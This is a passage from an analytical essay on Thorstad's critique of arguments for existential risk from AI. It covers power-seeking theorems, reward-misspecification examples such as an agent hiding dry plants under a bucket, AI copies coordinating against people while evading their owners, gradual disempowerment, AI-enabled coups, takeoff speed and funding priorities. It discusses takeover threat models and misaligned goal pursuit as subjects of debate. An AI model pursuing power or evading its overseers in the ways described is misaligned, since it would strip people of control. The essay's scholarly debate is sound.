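His main criticism targets an earlier step in the argument, the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals, which is nearly trivial, since even toddlers and toads would get more of what they want if they controlled more resources. A stronger claim is that such agents will probably pursue power. The argument needs a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range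 of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

The distinction is useful, but Thorstad's strongest claim requires more than Carlsmith has to show. Carlsmith's fourth premise says that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, which could be true even if most intelligent agents would not. Each of these systems doesn't have to want total control either, because many systems could disempower people together. But if only a few systems seek power, they have to overcome all the other AI systems as well as people, which makes the fifth premise harder to believe.

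One reason to expect a system to have goals that bad is that designers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. Another reason is that goals learned in training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to seek keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

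Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that no known example comes close to the misalignment the argument requires. Modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

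That answer is weak evidence about how a system would behave while pursuing a goal over months. Thorstad's own earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and GPT-4o's reply mainly demonstrates understanding. The key-collecting agent is also weaker evidence than he suggests. It did little damage partly because it was too simple to do much, so the harmless outcome does not show how bad its goals were. Still, Thorstad is right that a slightly wrong goal is not enough to establish the risk. People who argue for AI risk have to explain why training would produce systems that care so little about people that they would take control from them, and toy examples do not explain that.

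### Theorems about power-seeking

Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. In the best-known result, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that for most possible goals, in a certain sense of "most", the best policy keeps options open.

For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with two states, A and B, where it can stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, the agent does better to stay on. If the room had 99 states, staying on would be best in 99 percent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this and conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

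Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown does not amount to disempowering humanity. An agent may keep its options open in order to help people or save the whales. He then applies the counting method to a case where the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the room has 99, Dreamland is best in about 91 percent of the assignments. Either people can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states does not predict what agents will do.

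More seriously, nobody picks an AI system's goals at random from all possible assignments. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more possible assignments that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to be a criminal. Training also shapes an AI system's values, though imperfectly, and the theorem does not model training. Thorstad also objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers and treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they should not.

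These objections seem right about the theorem. Turner has since accepted that the theorem is not interesting for what it shows about optimal policies for a reward function, though he thinks such results may be informative about the goals that a system represents internally. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a different formal framework and reaches a more moderate conclusion. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the idea may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring.

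However, Carlsmith's argument does not depend on the theorems, because it can rest on the difficulty of controlling what training produces. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also review power-seeking as a separate argument from the singularity hypothesis. The criticism leaves Carlsmith's fourth premise without full support, and better evidence about trained systems could strengthen or weaken it.

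### How powerful would the systems have to be?

Instead of superpowers, Carlsmith lists more ordinary abilities: hacking, making money, coordinating, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith does not show in enough detail how these would add up to permanent disempowerment. For a sense of scale, he cites Ord's view that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. The comparison is inexact because a nuclear arsenal runs out, whereas an intelligent adversary could adjust to the response and try again.

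Hacking and persuasion could plausibly bring a system money or access to other people's computers, but that falls far short of an existential catastrophe. Nobody has demonstrated anything like the control a hostile system would need to cause one. It would have to hold many networks while their owners used AI to defend them or disconnected machines. It would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people still largely provide. It would also have to get governments and armies to give up control, which is much harder than getting someone to send money, and then keep that control indefinitely.

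### Very large numbers of AI workers

AI systems might pose a risk through their numbers, even if none were more capable than a skilled person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Together, the copies could earn money, do research and build up military strength, much as a hostile country could.

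Identical copies might make poor researchers because they are so alike, but their likeness could help them here, since copies with the same bad goal might cooperate easily. It could also make them easier to catch, because a test that exposed the bad goal in one copy would expose it in all of them.

The argument therefore supports the claim about ability better than the claim about dominance. Copies of one model could act as a single force, but if several companies run rival models with different goals, the argument needs to explain why those models would side with each other against people. The copies would also need to keep access to their computers long enough to organise while their owners were watching them. If companies and governments had already handed most of their work to AI, removing it would be disruptive, and the copies would start from a much stronger position.

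### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, any company or country that keeps relying on people falls behind its competitors. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them. Lost influence in one area can then speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws.

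Thorstad's question about dominance doesn't apply to this argument, which doesn't require a dominant system. It doesn't require AI to have extraordinary abilities either, though AI would have to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence. Slow progress helps people resist a sudden takeover, but it protects them less here if each step is profitable and nobody has a good moment to refuse.

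The weak point in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is whether the result would be permanent and catastrophic. People would begin with votes, property and legal authority over the machines, and voters who saw their influence shrinking could try to tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for humans. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several senses of disempowerment and argues that many could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. A population that lives comfortably but has little say in how the economy runs has lost something important, but it may still have a good future. The argument depends on a worse outcome, in which people can no longer change course even when it harms them.

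### People who use AI to seize power or destroy

The threat can also come from ambitious people using AI, rather than from a misaligned AI system. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that could replace them and were loyal to one leader would remove this check. The danger would be greater if someone secretly built such loyalties into widely used systems, or if a small group had sole access to the most capable ones.

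This argument does not require an AI system to seek power, so Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence does not apply. But a coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers could extend their control across the world or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. An intelligence explosion would make global control easier by giving one project a large lead. Without one, the threat to individual countries remains, but the argument needs another explanation of how the rulers would gain global control. Thorstad said in the interview that he had become more worried about authoritarianism. He described technology as one of its tools and said that this concern does not require stories about hypothetical futures.

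Of all the alternatives, misuse depends least on AI becoming much more capable or independent. A person who wants to cause mass death supplies the bad goal, and AI only has to help with something like a biological weapon or an attack on vital infrastructure. No system or group has to dominate afterwards. But the attack has to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and it could kill millions of people without doing either. The step from a terrible disaster to an existential one is especially large for misuse. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) lists nine posts about biological risk in a series called *Exaggerating the risks*, including two on claims about language models.

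### The weak singularity hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson weaken the first premise of the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument instead of dropping it. In *Rebooting the singularity*, they describe the singularity hypothesis broadly, as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that even the weak version, without the most extreme growth, is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one.

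In the interview, recorded in October 2025, Thorstad called this "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". He said that until very recently everybody had understood the hypothesis to involve accelerating growth and a break in history. He also said its defenders were using the word "weak" to back away from their earlier claims.

Definitions of the singularity vary, though Thorstad's has good support. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, describes the idea as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the term to a mid-century idea of progress approaching something like a vertical limit. But Toby Walsh noted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase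 to far more than human intelligence, without saying that the rate must keep rising. The label "weak" had also been used already. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machines exceed human intelligence, from a strong one, in which their intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. That weak singularity is about a level of intelligence, while Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's is about the speed of progress.

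Thorstad is right that evidence for the weak hypothesis does not support the strong one. But a claim can still describe a real danger even if it is new or uses another claim's name. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but presents it as credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

The weak version would restore some of the original danger by making domination by a single project more plausible, but not likely. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present speed. That lead could matter a great deal in hacking or weapons research. It might still not be decisive, because rivals can steal or copy software, and factories and armies do not grow as fast as software improves.

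Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim is more convincing when the danger is a lack of time. Developers have to test a system, understand what went wrong and correct it before they build the next one, and rapid progress leaves less time for this even if it never becomes hyperbolic. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes no large jumps in capability as long as computing and research effort grow smoothly. It also assumes that AI may accelerate research through a feedback loop and that progress will not stop at the human level. These assumptions are compatible because small steps can follow each other quickly.

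Rapid AI progress could cause trouble even if every system did what its developers wanted. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that it would force governments and other institutions to make major decisions much faster than they were built to, with little time to deliberate or learn from mistakes. AI might help with some of those decisions, but others would have to be made before it was capable enough to help.

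## Which priorities change if the explosion premise is dropped?

Doubting an intelligence explosion lowers the estimated risk from AI, but how far depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. A simple formula separates the two cases:

total risk = p × (risk given an explosion) + (1 − p) × (risk without one)

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 20 percent with an intelligence explosion and 5 percent without one. Someone who lowers their probability of an explosion from 30 percent to 5 percent lowers the total risk from 9.5 percent to 5.75 percent. If the risk without an explosion were only 0.1 percent, the total would fall from about 6.1 percent to 1.1 percent. The premise therefore matters most to people who think the risk is low without an explosion.

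In the first example, the source of the risk changes more than its size. The explosion's share of the total falls from 63 percent to 17 percent. A person who accepts Thorstad's argument might keep working on AI risk but switch to different problems. The result also depends on whether rapid but less extreme progress counts as an explosion. Anyone who classifies the weak singularity hypothesis as "no explosion" should assign a higher risk to the no-explosion case.

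### Can the work wait?

Thorstad argues that people who expect a more distant threat must explain why anyone should act now. Safety methods for today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for rule-based expert systems might do little for deep learning. Later generations will also know more and have more money, and fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, may compete for that money.

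These are good reasons to wait if powerful AI is far away, but dropping the explosion premise doesn't show that it is. AI could reach human level soon and then improve steadily. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treats it as plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that larger training runs could bring AI close to the level of human researchers within a decade, even without a feedback loop in software.

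Some forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon assume that AI will speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, automated coding and research lead quickly to superintelligence. A reader who rejects that acceleration should expect superintelligence later than it arrives in the scenario, but has less reason to change their estimate of when AI will first be able to do the research.

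The same distinction matters to a donor deciding when to spend. Money that earns 5 percent a year grows by 63 percent in ten years. If a dollar would do as much good then as now, waiting does more good on average unless there is more than about a 39 percent chance that it will be too late to help. That chance depends mainly on when powerful AI arrives. A fast takeoff also raises it, because there would be less time to spend the money once the danger became obvious.

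### Plans for fast and slow takeoffs

Some plans make sense only if AI improves very quickly, while others would be useful at almost any speed.

| Choice | Dependence on a fast takeoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for one system that could dominate the world | Heavy | Slower progress gives rivals time to catch up |
| Limiting automated AI research | Heavy | The main aim is to prevent dangerous acceleration |
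| Pausing the development of leading models | Moderate | A pause also buys time against other AI dangers |
| Monitoring automated AI research | Light | It would show whether progress is accelerating |
| Making current kinds of systems safer | Light | People already use them widely |
| Protecting models from theft | Light | A stolen model can do harm at any speed |
| Rules against concentrated power | Moderate | A fast takeoff gives the leader a larger advantage |
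| Windfall clauses | Moderate | Automation could bring huge profits without an explosion |
| Spending now instead of later | Moderate | The date of arrival matters more |

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* links fast takeoffs with a sudden loss of control or concentration of power, and slow ones with gradual disempowerment. Even a slow takeoff is dramatic, with growth accelerating over five to twenty years. Revenue from AI pays for more chips and robots, which generate more revenue, and better algorithms contribute little.

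Google DeepMind's researchers plan mainly for systems they can already foresee. They want safety measures that a developer could quickly add to today's training methods, such as monitoring a model's behavior and restricting its access to other systems. Their plan relies on testing these measures and correcting mistakes as models improve, so they assume there will be no large jumps in capability relative to computing power and research effort. If automated researchers suddenly did ten times as much work, a year's normal progress might take only weeks, and the assumption would still hold.

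In that case, the researchers expect to need AI to speed up safety research too, and they admit it may help capabilities research more than safety research. They leave the new dangers of superintelligence for later work. Someone who doubts an explosion therefore has reason to be more confident in this safety research, because there would be more time to test and fix it. Thorstad's worry that methods could become obsolete still applies, since the researchers say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new approach replaced the current one.

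MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster change, with AI probably compressing a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They want governments to prepare for new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power and disputes over the rights of digital minds. Even in their conservative scenario, where AI matches human researchers just as training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop follows, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.

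That scenario is less conservative than it looks, because it assumes algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing, and larger computers may have produced some of the past gains. The extra chips for running AI would by themselves multiply research effort a thousandfold. That is about enough for a century of progress in a decade in MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest model, but only a tenth of what they think is needed when they allow for slow physical experiments.

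Their list of early tasks is useful even to someone who rejects the timetable. They would leave a few problems, such as nanotechnology, mostly to later AI systems. Other tasks should start early because treaties take years to negotiate and some opportunities disappear. For example, the United States and China might agree to share power while neither knows which of them will lead in AI, but once one has won, it has little reason to agree. Although a slower takeoff would leave more time for negotiation, it would still be easier to limit power before anyone had too much of it.

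One of their suggestions is to speed up algorithmic research now, so that less room for improvement remains when the explosion starts and its fastest phase is less abrupt. Without an explosion, this would make dangerous systems arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

Limits on automated research raise a similar problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They expect these measures to cost little or do some good even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The recommendations include incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better security against model theft.

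Under their version of pacing, companies would move staff and computing power away from the riskiest automated research only after it passed a set threshold, and would use them for safety work or to spread the benefits of existing AI. A sceptic who expects nobody to reach the threshold has little reason to oppose such a rule. An immediate pause is harder to accept, because it would delay those benefits whether or not progress was about to accelerate. As of August 2026, the evidence on whether progress was speeding up was mixed. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's own tests pointed to faster progress, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

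Windfall clauses would bind technology companies to share profits above a certain level. Thorstad says they would be among the world's most important policy issues if the singularity hypothesis were true, and that they become less urgent if progress is slower. But AI could produce enormous profits by replacing workers, without becoming vastly more intelligent than people. 80,000 Hours describes an Epoch AI model in which, once AI can do a tenth of economically important tasks, investment in chips doubles economic output within five years. That forecast is also bold. Thorstad finds such economic claims highly contentious but accepts that they deserve serious consideration.

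### Money for AI safety or global health

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis helped move philanthropic money away from global health and development. He mainly means money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. In his Into AI Safety interview, he said that such movements had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", away from work that saves a life for about $5,000. More than a million people a year, many of them children, still die of preventable tropical diseases.

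The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, added up the grants for 2024. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $136 million to AI safety and about $280 million to global health and wellbeing. All philanthropic spending on AI safety came to roughly $180 million. These figures don't support a shift of billions a year into AI safety, at least in 2024. A shift of hundreds of millions is possible, especially if work on pandemics and other existential risks counts. But we can't tell from spending totals how much of the money would otherwise have gone to health.

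Haimes also pointed out that private investment in AI was about $150 billion that year, more than 800 times the spending on safety. Thorstad replied that effective altruists care about what the next dollar achieves, so they need a strong reason to take it from well-tested health programmes. He is right that a small budget is not a reason to increase it. But useful projects are more likely to still lack money when the budget is small, provided that people know how to make AI safer.

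At $5,000 a life, $136 million would save about 27,000 people. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, AI safety work would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 300,000 to match this. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the total risk if the total is 5.75 percent, but more than all of it if the total is one in a million.

So the case for AI safety funding can succeed without an intelligence explosion, and without giving any weight to future generations. But the evidence for it is weaker than for a malaria charity, which can count nets and estimate deaths prevented. Nobody can measure a change of one in 300,000 in the risk of extinction, and a badly chosen project might even increase that risk.

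Thorstad also wants more attention to present dangers from AI. He says that funders have narrowed "AI safety" to extinction, which makes it harder to pay for work on military AI or the theft of information by foreign governments. He adds that paying researchers in California concentrates wealth, while giving malaria nets or cash to poor people spreads it. Present and future concerns conflict less in areas such as computer security, where improvements protect people now and would also make it harder to steal a dangerous model.

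### Arguments about the long-term future

Some of Thorstad's other objections to longtermist priorities do not start from takeoff speed. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because it protects a vast future. Part of his argument uses a simple model developed with Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

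v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If r is 1 percent, doing so raises it from 99 centuries to 100. Either way, the gain is one century's value, which is large but not astronomical. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a century when r is 1 percent, but only a twentieth of a century when r is 20 percent, because a catastrophe would probably still happen soon afterward.

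Longtermists can avoid this result if humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.002 percent in every later one, surviving this century would bring an expected 50,000 more centuries, and removing the present risk would add 10,000 centuries in expectation.

An intelligence explosion is one way to justify such a fall. On this argument, if AI does not destroy humanity, it will become intelligent enough to protect people from every other threat. Thorstad said in the interview that anyone who attributes such powers to AI without a singularity has to explain where they come from. For a longtermist, doubting the explosion can therefore weaken the case for AI safety in two ways, by lowering the estimated risk from AI and by making a safe future afterwards seem less likely.

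The defence needs the risk to fall enormously and stay low, but it does not need a fast takeoff. If the high risk lasted for five centuries before it fell, removing this century's share would still be worth about 4,100 centuries. AI might lower the risk slowly, but a ten-thousandfold drop would be hard to achieve with systems that are only somewhat better than people. Thorstad also rejects three explanations for such a drop that do not rely on AI, namely settling space, growing richer and becoming wiser.

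In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad criticises how longtermists calculate the value of their work. One mistake is to confuse risk over the whole future with risk over a shorter period. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the average risk must be below about 1.4 in a million per century. A project that makes only this century safer therefore cannot raise the chance of lasting a billion years by one in a million unless later centuries will be extremely safe anyway.

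Thorstad also says that these calculations ignore background risk and population dynamics. Even if a project succeeds, other catastrophes could still end humanity, and a future with room for trillions of people will not necessarily contain that many. None of these corrections depends on how quickly AI improves. However, the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper notes that Thorstad broadly assumes there is no time of perils, meaning a period of high risk followed by much safer centuries. If AI did make later centuries very safe, background risk would matter much less.

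A reader commenting on Thorstad's 2024 blog update complained that Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had not visibly responded to these papers, and that longtermists offered almost no explicit numerical models. However, Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* extends the model from *High risk, low reward* to allow for risks that change over time, different kinds of growth in value, and projects whose effects vary in duration. Such models can show which assumptions make a project valuable, but someone still has to estimate how much the project lowers the risk.

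### Choosing a career

Someone who went into AI safety only because they expected an explosion should compare it again with work on health, poverty or other problems. Someone more worried about misuse, power-seeking AI or a gradual loss of human influence has less reason to leave, but may have reason to choose a different job within the field. Slower progress makes long training more worthwhile, as well as careers in government and other institutions where influence takes years to build. It also weakens the case for leaving a degree to join a project that expects superintelligence next year.

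Powerful AI may still arrive early enough to affect these plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine learning researchers can influence companies now by choosing where to work, and would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. This could happen without an explosion, so a researcher who wants to use that influence has reason to act before there is proof that AI progress is accelerating.

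Personal skills also matter more when choosing a career than when choosing where to donate. A donor can move money from AI safety to malaria nets in an afternoon, but an epidemiologist would need years to become a good machine learning researcher, and might do less good as one. Skills in computer security, law and public policy transfer more easily between AI and other problems. People who most want to be confident that their work helps someone will find few better options than Thorstad's advice to feed the hungry and heal the sick, however fast AI improves.
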